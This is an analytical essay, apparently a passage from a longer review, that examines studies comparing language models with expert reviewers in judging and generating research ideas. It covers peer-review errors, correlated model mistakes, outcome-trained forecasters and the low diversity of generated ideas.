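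Other studies of rejected manuscripts are more favorable to reviewers and editors. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected papers with the median paper in the journals that later published them. For 93% of the rejecting journals, the rejected papers were cited less, and on average they received only 40% as many citations. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed submissions to a journal of social simulation, whose articles averaged 34.4 citations. The manuscripts it rejected averaged 13.7 citations if another journal published them, and fewer if they appeared in other forms.

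Reviews also help predict how often rejected papers will be cited. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study by Card and DellaVigna of submissions to economics journals. Papers with better reviews were more likely to become some of the journal's most cited. Rejected papers with better reviews also went on to draw more citations than other rejected papers, a difference that acceptance by the journal can't explain.

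This evidence is compatible with a serious shared error about a small class of work. Suppose 5% of proposals are highly novel and as good on average as the rest. A panel judges conventional proposals perfectly but scores every highly novel proposal two standard deviations below its true merit. The panel's scores would still correlate with merit at about 0.92, far higher than any real panel's. Yet if the funder accepted the top-scoring quarter of all proposals, it would fund about one in 240 of the highly novel ones, though one in four deserved funding. So high overall validity, for a panel or for a model trained on its scores, doesn't rule out such an error.

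The authors' status may produce another shared error. CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science* reports on a study of submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*, which accepted 5.3% of papers by women and 6.4% of papers by men. Gaps related to the authors' status, team size and research topic were considerably larger. These comparisons are between different papers, and better-known authors may submit better work. An experimenter would have to show reviewers the same manuscript under different names to isolate the effect of a name. Even then, reviewers' scores would not contain the whole effect, because editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* before review, and a model trained only on reviews would learn nothing from those rejections.

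Prestige can't explain the novelty penalty at the medical school, where reviewers did not see the applicants' names.

### Ideas rated before and after the experiments

The studies so far rely on citations or on no outcome at all. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas. In an earlier experiment, experts in language processing had rated ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had proposed them, and preferred the AI's. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas and wrote short papers. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

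The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and ended up lower on each. With one average score per idea, the final differences are not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. It does show that the first raters had overestimated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

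That overestimate is the clearest case of shared error in this section. The raters had scored the AI ideas 1.2 points above the human ideas on expected effectiveness, but after the experiments the AI ideas were 0.7 points behind. Random noise would have raised some scores and lowered others, not consistently favored the AI ideas. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated ones, so the drop was not just regression to the mean. Adding raters would have made the original panel more confident in the same mistake, and a model trained on its scores would have learned to prefer the AI ideas.

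The reviewers' comments suggest that the ratings made before the experiments went wrong because raters often assumed a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. They almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and doubts about how widely a method would apply. One AI proposal relied on part of a dataset that doesn't exist. Reviewers praised another for its planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher carrying out the project used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

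Raters made some of these errors because they couldn't have known the experimental results in advance. But a careful rater could have noticed that the dataset didn't exist, or noticed the cost of recruiting native speakers.

Si and colleagues also compared each idea's scores before and after the experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the measure and on who had proposed the idea. These figures are weak evidence because, with about 20 ideas in each group, a correlation can easily be off by 0.4. Noise in both sets of scores would also push the correlations towards zero. Noise might therefore explain why raters failed to pick out the best ideas within each group, but it can't explain why they misjudged the AI ideas as a group.

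The final scores are still opinions. The second reviewers came from a similar population to the first, so if the whole field overrates a fashionable kind of result, both sets of scores contain that error. The comparison could reveal only errors that the experiments exposed. The study also covered only new ways of prompting language models, which people can test within three months. Raters may make more errors, or different ones, on ideas that take years to test.

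### When scientists' errors cancel

In that study, the raters' average forecast of effectiveness was almost exactly right for the human ideas. They had presumably read many proposals by people and knew roughly how such projects turn out. They may have judged the AI ideas by the same signs of quality, even though those signs no longer meant the same thing. For example, a colleague who writes a detailed plan has usually given some thought to whether it can work, but a language model can write one without doing so.

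This suggests that scientists' errors cancel best on work that resembles what they have seen succeed and fail before. Boudreau and colleagues cite supporting research, which finds that experts' accuracy can drop sharply, sometimes below that of a simple statistical rule, when they apply their knowledge outside the area where they acquired it. If the experts all learned the same rule from the same kinds of case, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

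The raters accurately predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas, but their predictions for individual ideas had a correlation of only 0.02 with actual effectiveness. A funder choosing among those ideas would have gained little from the panel.

How much of the work reviewers can see also affects how well they judge it. The economists in Card and DellaVigna's study could see the results in the finished papers they judged, and their opinions predicted citations. The raters in the ideation study had to guess the results. The two studies measured success differently, so comparing them can't prove this, but the contrast fits the reviewers' comments. One said that an idea's value depended entirely on how the experiments turned out.

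Bringing in reviewers from other fields may not reduce the bias against novelty, even though outsiders cited novel papers more than the authors' own colleagues did. In the medical school study, Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers further from a topic penalised novelty less than specialists did. Their estimate is imprecise, and all the reviewers were medical researchers at one institution, so people from more distant fields might still have judged differently. The outsiders in the citation study also had an easier judgment to make, because they had read the finished paper and cited it when they had a use for it, while reviewers had to predict from a proposal whether the research would be useful.

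Experts cannot easily identify what their whole field has overlooked. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature published up to 2025, then compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched none of the papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas, which is the likelier explanation. But some may have been good ideas that the field had missed, and experts who shared its blind spots would have rated those poorly too. Researchers would have to carry out some of the proposals to find out which explanation is right.

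### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from text that scientists wrote, so they may pick up scientists' shared errors even before anyone trains them on review scores. The evidence about novelty is mixed. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews emphasized technical validity and discussed novelty less than expert reviews did. Complaints about AI reviews at AAAI were similar. Zhong and colleagues cite other studies in which models disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound.

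None of this shows that models inherit the reviewers' penalty. A model that gives little weight to novelty might penalise a new idea less than people do, or fail to give it credit. A direct test would give the model pairs of proposals that differ in novelty but are otherwise as similar as possible, and compare its preferences with those of human reviewers. Researchers could test for prestige bias more easily by changing only the author's name. Removing the names may not fully hide an author's prestige, since a proposal that mentions expensive equipment or cites its author's earlier work reveals some of the same information.

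*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured more directly whether different models make the same mistakes. It compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice results and 71 on another, counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and found substantial agreement. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher among models with shared characteristics and among more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer key may partly explain the result for accurate models, because good models will agree on the right answer even when the key marks it wrong.

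*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, which implies an average of about 61%. On some questions, every model chose the same wrong answer.

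Shared mistakes limit how much a panel of models can gain by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may account for part of that gap, since their votes counted as much as the best model's.

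The paper also reports that for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but it overstates the case by describing the group as collectively knowing the answer. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing independently would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

These tests used questions with known answers, and the level of agreement between models may be higher or lower when they judge research. Still, a funder that replaced five reviewers with five language models could not assume it had five independent opinions. If it trained all five on the same reviewers' scores, they would share another source of error.

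## Models against experts in predicting research results

A model trained on experimental results does not learn from reviewers, so it cannot pick up their shared mistakes. Other models in recent contests learned from citations, journals' decisions, or only general text. The training signal matters as much as the score, because only a win by a model trained on judgments would be evidence that a model can surpass research experts by imitating them.

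### Learning from experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. One pair, for example, consists of two methods of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The winner is the idea that does better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) in the paper that compared them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs with known winners and gave it a program that finds and summarises related papers. This is outcome training because the labels come from benchmark results rather than anyone's opinion of the ideas.

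On 1,585 test pairs, the system picked the winner 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning got about 52%, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but they used a strict scoring rule, showing each model every pair in both orders and counting a pair as wrong if the answer changed. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean it was right on 65% of the others. Fine-tuning may have taught the model partly to judge ideas and partly to give the same answer in both orders.

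For the human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 harder pairs, with five researchers on each topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair.

| | Pairs right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| Vote of five researchers | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the vote did. Two equally good forecasters whose mistakes were unrelated would differ by at least that much roughly 15% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

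The comparison with the best researcher is even weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues picked the best researcher on each topic after seeing the scores, with about nine pairs per topic. If five people had guessed by flipping coins, the best of them on each topic would have averaged 69%. The best researchers' 60% therefore doesn't show that any of them had skill at the task, and beating it by two pairs doesn't establish transcendence.

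The researchers' mistakes do not look like pure noise. Coin-flippers would agree with their own five-person majority 69% of the time, and the researchers agreed with theirs 75% of the time. They shared some opinions, in other words, but those opinions did not point to the winner. Wen and colleagues report that people often fell for mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work, while the system did not. A model trained to imitate these researchers would, at a low temperature, give the majority's answer and score about 49%. (With so few pairs, the vote's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.)

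The system was biased toward ideas more tailored to a specific task. It was right 81% of the time when the more tailored idea won, and 62% when it lost. Reviewers may also favor work from famous laboratories, but adding the names of such laboratories to the losing ideas did not noticeably lower the system's accuracy.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) reported a similar result with a much smaller model. The researchers built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on most of these pairs, scored 77.1% on the rest, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The study compared models only with each other, so it does not show how they compare with human researchers.

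Predicting the winner in some of these pairs probably takes little foresight. One pair compares a one-class support vector machine, an older statistical method, with a neural network for detecting modern cyber threats. Leaderboards mix methods from different years, and later methods usually score higher. Mule and colleagues checked whether their model simply favoured recent ideas and found that it still performed well.

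In both studies, the most accurate model was trained only on the winner's label and gave no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. A version of Mule and colleagues' model that gave reasons for its predictions was 71% accurate. For now, a laboratory that wants the most accurate forecasts has to accept them without written reasoning that its researchers can check.

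### Whether the models already knew the answers

When a language model is tested on published results, those results may already be in its original training data, a problem called leakage. Every test pair in Wen and colleagues' study includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search program could retrieve only earlier papers. Wen and colleagues also discarded three of the researchers' 225 answers because the researcher answering had already read about both ideas.

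A cutoff date doesn't remove every leak. The descriptions of the ideas come from finished papers, and authors describe a method differently once they know which parts of it worked. Wen and colleagues had a model write the descriptions and told it to leave out results, but it could not undo the authors' choices about how to present their methods.

They therefore ran a second test on the unpublished projects that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. This was the cleanest test of the system but, with only 33 outcomes, also the least precise. The fine-tuned system predicted 21 of them correctly, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so if one side won most of the comparisons, always picking that side would beat 50% too.

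The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent work. Such general knowledge isn't leakage, but it comes from a literature that contains scientists' opinions as well as their results, so "trained on outcomes" describes only the last stage of the model's training.

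The main test in Mule and colleagues' study was not split by date, so the models may have read about both ideas in a pair. GPT-5 could have benefited from this too, but it still did worse. Mule and colleagues report that the skill also carried over to a second test set, built from papers in other fields published in 2024 or later. Exposure may help less than expected. In Zhong and colleagues' study, models that might have seen the 2026 papers came no closer to anticipating them than models trained earlier.

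The best-known claim that language models predict results better than scientists do comes from BrainBench, a neuroscience test by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues. The models learned from text, and some had extra training on the scientific literature. According to Wen and colleagues, a language model changes the results in a published abstract but not the background or methods, and the forecaster must say which version is the original.

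Wen and colleagues object that this test is too easy, because even a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, an old and small model, scores above 80%. Another problem is that researchers know their result when they write the background of an abstract, and they usually lead up to it. A reader can therefore pick the original by noticing that the altered result doesn't fit the introduction, without any idea how the experiment would go. The models may still be better than neuroscientists at this, but the test is weaker evidence about choosing experiments that nobody has run. The models' success also can't be credited to imitation alone, since scientific papers contain experimental results as well as researchers' opinions.

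### Learning from citations

Citation counts are also an outcome, though they depend partly on researchers' opinions. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of models called SciJudge on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. A model reads both papers' titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and is rewarded if it picks the paper with more citations.

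The 30-billion-parameter version of SciJudge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no special training, got 81.6%. That difference of eleven pairs could easily be due to chance, so the main finding is that a fairly small model can be trained to match a large one. Tong and colleagues compared SciJudge only with other models, not with human experts.

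*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), which used SciJudge to choose between research ideas, comes closest to comparing the model with humans. It found that two human annotators and the model made the same choice about likely impact in 46 of 60 cases, but nobody knows which of them was right in the other 14.

SciJudge did equally well on papers published after its training data ended, scoring 83.1% on papers from 2025. It also kept most of its gains when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution, so it had learned more than which laboratories are famous. But the 2025 papers had less than two years to collect citations, which is too little time to judge highly novel papers, because Wang and colleagues found that these gain recognition slowly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels miss papers whose influence comes late.

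SciJudge also picked the paper with the higher ICLR review score 88.5% of the time, though it had never trained on review scores. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the gaps between papers may be wider in one test than in the other. Even so, what SciJudge learned from citations seems to overlap heavily with what reviewers like, so replacing reviewers' scores with citations may remove much less of a field's shared opinion than one would hope.

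### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, come closest to showing that a model can beat experts by imitating them. They turned published articles from eight fields into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. Experts sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige, and language models learned to predict the tier of the journal that had published each article. This is imitation training because the tier reflects the decisions of editors and reviewers, as well as authors' choices about where to submit.

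In management, Gong and colleagues recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 junior researchers, to label the same 120 pitches:

| | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven leading general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |
| One junior researcher | 31.7% |
| One senior expert | 36.2% |
| Vote of junior researchers (about 21 per pitch) | 40.8% |
| Vote of senior experts (about 3 per pitch) | 41.6% |
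| Best fine-tuned model (4 billion parameters) | 59.2% |

The votes leave out tied pitches, which probably helped the humans. The model's lead is too large to be luck, and it can't come from averaging out the panelists' random errors. Twenty-one juniors did no better than three seniors, so a bigger panel would have stayed far below 59%. Unlike the panels, the model had 4,479 examples of what the journals had published.

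Those same journals' decisions also determine the correct answers in the test. If a top journal rejected a brilliant idea and a minor journal published it, the correct answer is "minor". The editors and reviewers whose decisions the model learned from would score 100% by definition, so the test cannot show whether the model exceeds them. It shows only that the model predicts their decisions better than their colleagues can.

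Part of the lead also comes from knowing where the tiers begin and end. The senior experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on the tier labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 38.8% on the labels, but 77.3% when asked which of two pitches came from a higher tier. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on this pairwise task from 76.0% to 84.3%. General-purpose models could evidently rank pitches fairly well even when they couldn't name the tiers, and the experts might also have closed some of the gap if they had compared pairs.

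The results from other fields raise another doubt. In psychology, the best model named the correct tier 85.5% of the time. That is suspiciously high, given how often two NeurIPS committees disagreed about the same full papers. A pitch without methods or results can hardly contain enough information about quality to support such accuracy. More likely, the model could often infer the kind of journal from the pitch, because journals favour particular topics and authors submit accordingly. Gong and colleagues reply that untuned models, which had presumably learned the journal rankings, scored near chance. But those models had no examples matching pitches to tiers, so their scores don't rule out this explanation.

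They also tested whether the models depended on wording by cutting each pitch down to a short statement of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, which is still above the experts' vote on the full pitches. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, which had done about as well on the full pitches, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

Across the eight fields, the models were right 94.6% of the time on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest, while the management experts were no more confident when right than when wrong. An editor could use the models' confidence to sort submissions, if the aim is to sort them as journals already do.

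### Untrained models against researchers

General-purpose models not trained for the task tend to do worse than researchers, although here too the answer key consists of opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

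Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, matched 60% of them, narrowly above chance, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The true gap may be larger, because if two researchers agree 77% of the time and each strays from the group's view independently, someone who knew that view exactly would match about 87% of the labels.

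Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to putting too much weight on how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning.

*TASTE* came closest to imitation when it showed the models examples of researchers' past preferences, which helped some models but not others. Judging by their written justifications, the models seemed to pick up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair to both sides, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web.

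Discussion and filtering greatly raised the human figure. Before either, two researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. *TASTE* therefore covers the comparisons on which researchers are most confident. On ordinary pairs, a model could hardly trail researchers by much, because they agree with each other so little.

Two other studies find specific weaknesses in models' judgments. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had models and experts judge which research questions were less obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose questions written by GPT-5.5 in 82% of comparisons and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose them in 52%, while the experts disagreed strongly. They noted that many generated questions copied the form of a research gap ("little is known about ...") without being original. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues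 (2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Zhong and colleagues' remark that models rate unsound ideas as sound is based on this work, but the reviewers had read the complete papers and could see flaws that a proposal might not reveal.

Other comparisons appear more favorable to the models. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts who scored 50 proposals correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The paper calls these levels comparable, but by the formula for averaging reviewers, a third expert who agreed equally well with the first two would correlate with their average at about 0.63, higher than any of the models. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed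 with one another, but the comparison used only ten pairs of reports.

*Ideation Arena* (2026) is larger, with over 6,000 expert votes on research proposals. Its 14 model judges matched the votes on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time and did worst on feasibility. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that no prompted model's ratings correlated with scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any dimension. By comparison, the ratings of two British grant reviewers of the same proposal correlated at only 0.24. More tellingly, the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, which makes them bad at rejecting ideas.

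### Whether imitation alone has beaten the experts

The table sorts the main contests by what the model learned from:

| | Training signal | Answer key | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Experimental results | Experimental results | 64.4% | 48.9% (vote) |
| Mule and colleagues | Experimental results | Experimental results | 77.1% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Published literature | Original abstracts | Over 80% | Lower |
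| Tong and colleagues | Citations | Citations | 82.7% | – |
| Gong and colleagues | Journals' decisions | Journals' decisions | 59.2% | 41.6% (vote) |
| Baig and colleagues | None for this task | Researchers' preferences | 60% | 77% |

None of these studies shows a model that learned only from judgments clearly beating experts when both are scored against actual results. Gong and colleagues trained a model to imitate judgments but did not score it against results. Wen and colleagues did use results, but their model was not trained by imitation, and its lead over experts was measured on 45 pairs.

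In every contest with a trained model except Luo and colleagues', the model was trained on the same kind of answers it was tested on, so the studies could not have shown whether a model that learned from opinions can predict experiments well. The only evidence on that question is indirect and comes from the vote in Wen and colleagues' study. If each researcher had been right 55% of the time, and their mistakes had been unrelated, a majority vote of five would have been right 59% of the time. The actual vote scored ten points lower. This would be expected if the researchers had little knowledge to pool or shared their mistakes, but 45 pairs are too few to be sure.

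A direct test would be practical with Wen and colleagues' 6,000 training pairs. Researchers would predict the winner of each pair without knowing the results, which would take about 900 hours of expert time at nine minutes per pair and one prediction each. One copy of a model would then learn from the predictions and another from the results, and both would be tested on the same new experiments. If the first copy beat the researchers' vote, it would have exceeded the experts by imitating them. The second copy's lead over the first would measure how much the errors in the researchers' predictions had reduced accuracy.

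## Idea-generation experiments and the loss of unusual ideas

In most of those contests, models judged ideas that someone else had written. When a model has to produce the ideas itself, sampling at a low temperature removes rare good ideas along with blunders.

Suppose a laboratory asks 100 researchers what it should study next. Fifty name the same safe project, 30 name a second and 16 name a third. Two suggest a project that cannot work, and two others suggest one that would transform the field. Counting votes would not distinguish these last two projects, because each has two backers. A model that imitated these researchers would suggest the transformative project 2% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, but only 0.1% of the time at 0.5. Over 100 suggestions, its chance of mentioning that project at least once would fall from 87% to 10%, as would its chance of mentioning the project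 that cannot work.

Giving up unusual moves to avoid blunders is a good exchange for a chess player, since one blunder can lose the game. A bad research idea does little harm if someone rejects it before spending money on it. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about new products, where success depends on the best idea rather than the average one. They explain that the best idea improves when there are more ideas, when the ideas are better on average, or when their quality varies more.

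### How similar generated ideas are

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which found that experts preferred AI research ideas to human ones, also tested how many different ideas a model can produce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. Each prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. A program then scored how similar each idea was in meaning to every earlier one, with 1 for identical meanings, and counted the idea as a duplicate if any score was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as the model generated more.

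This count may exaggerate the repetition because a late idea is compared with thousands of earlier ones. If just 0.3% of comparisons between truly different ideas scored above 0.8, an idea with 1,000 predecessors would have roughly a 95% chance of wrongly counting as a duplicate. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting examples, which makes large errors less likely, but they had no set of 4,000 human ideas for comparison.

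The same gap appears in a larger study of everyday requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, and two models sometimes produced identical sentences.

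Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will score as similar on this measure. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect.

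Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may be imitating human writing faithfully. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do have a human comparison. They gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies, all of which newer models have since replaced. Originality measures how far an answer strays from the prompt, and variability measures how much respondents differ from one another:

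| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

A single answer from a model was about as original as a person's, but the models' original answers were much alike. The gap in variety between models and people narrowed when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers, which rules out differences in style, but it remained wide (0.708 against 0.850). People who had taken the tests in person before chatbots became common gave answers about as varied as the new participants'. This study is better evidence of sameness than either of the other studies, although thinking of uses for a fork is very different from planning research.

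Training a model on outcomes does not necessarily protect unusual ideas either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a grid with several equally good destinations. Two training methods each produced a model that nearly always went to the same destination. A model earns the same average reward whether it divides its choices among equally good answers or always gives one of them, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety.

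In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated system carried out a model's research ideas and rewarded the model according to the results. The average idea improved but the best one did not, because the model converged on simple ideas that worked reliably.

### Raising the temperature

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a high temperature can bring back the rare ideas that a low one may remove, using 990 ideas at each setting. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories covered from 22 to 23 and the number of distinct combinations from 89 to 97. By comparison, 990 human ideas covered 28 categories and 209 combinations. At a temperature of 2, much of the text was too garbled to categorise.

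Terwiesch and colleagues likewise found that raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 changed its diversity score only from 0.618 to 0.679, and that temperatures above 1 often produced nonsense.

The proofs about voting treat each answer as a single choice, but a language model writes a proposal piece by piece, and the temperature applies to every piece. Raising the temperature therefore changes the wording long before it changes the idea, and it adds a small risk of nonsense at each step. If each word independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-word proposal would have an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong word.

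As temperature rises, quality can fall before the text visibly breaks down. *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024) found this when GPT-4o-mini had to guess the rule behind a set of examples. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) gave stories, poems and solutions to practical problems a combined score for originality and quality. That score rose with temperature at first, then fell as quality deteriorated.

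Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method that makes high temperatures safer by excluding words to which the model assigns a very low probability. Even at a temperature of 2, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

### Changing the prompt or the sources

Changing a model's instructions adds more variety than raising the temperature, but much of that variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of the answers' spread more than tripled, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea also roughly doubled, and the researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

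Wenger and Kenett's strongest prompt asked for bold answers and offered the model $200 for the highest score. It raised variability on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, about two-fifths of the way to the human level, and slightly increased originality. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that special briefs and prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

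Terwiesch and colleagues had more success with ideas for products that students could buy for under $50. Pooling ideas from several companies' models increased diversity, and so did asking a model to reason step by step or giving it a different persona each time. The most effective methods brought diversity almost to the human level. One particularly effective method had people identify unmet needs and a model propose solutions, so people still did part of the creative work. Increasing the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000 also steadily widened the range they covered, although the models still had difficulty producing some kinds of idea that people had thought of.

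The success of pooling is hard to reconcile with Wenger and Kenett's results, in which models from different companies varied barely more than five models from one company (0.445 against 0.441). The studies used different tasks and models, so a laboratory that wants variety should test pooling on its own questions.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Unlike these tests, *IdeaTaste* directly measures whether models' research ideas resemble the ones that scientists pursue. For this benchmark, Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026. It covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

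Zhong and colleagues used two measures of how well the proposals matched papers. For citations, they compared reference lists. For ideas, a language model compared summaries of the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and gave more weight to the parts that papers seldom share. They then compared the results with how well the 2026 papers matched one another.

On average, the proposals reached about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is low because researchers also differ from one another. Papers on machine learning systems, for example, matched one another's ideas at 13.6% on this scale. Part of the gap arises because each set of 300 proposals had to cover between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. But when Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, matching rose only slightly and then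 levelled off.

The proposals were also much more alike than the papers. With no topic assigned, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals in machine learning systems scored 17% for idea diversity, compared with 85% for the human papers. The human papers scored higher even though there were 17 times as many of them, and a paper in a larger set is more likely to have a close neighbour.

Assigning topics removed most of this sameness but didn't bring the proposals much closer to human research. In the same field, K2 Horizon's diversity rose from 49% to 83% when each proposal had an assigned topic, but its idea matching rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. A model's proposals can therefore be nearly as varied as a research community's and still differ from them.

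A low matching score doesn't mean that a model proposes worse ideas. A model that consistently chose better projects than researchers did would also score low, and this benchmark could not distinguish it from a model that chose badly. Zhong and colleagues say that matching does not measure merit. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer in most areas and got the highest.

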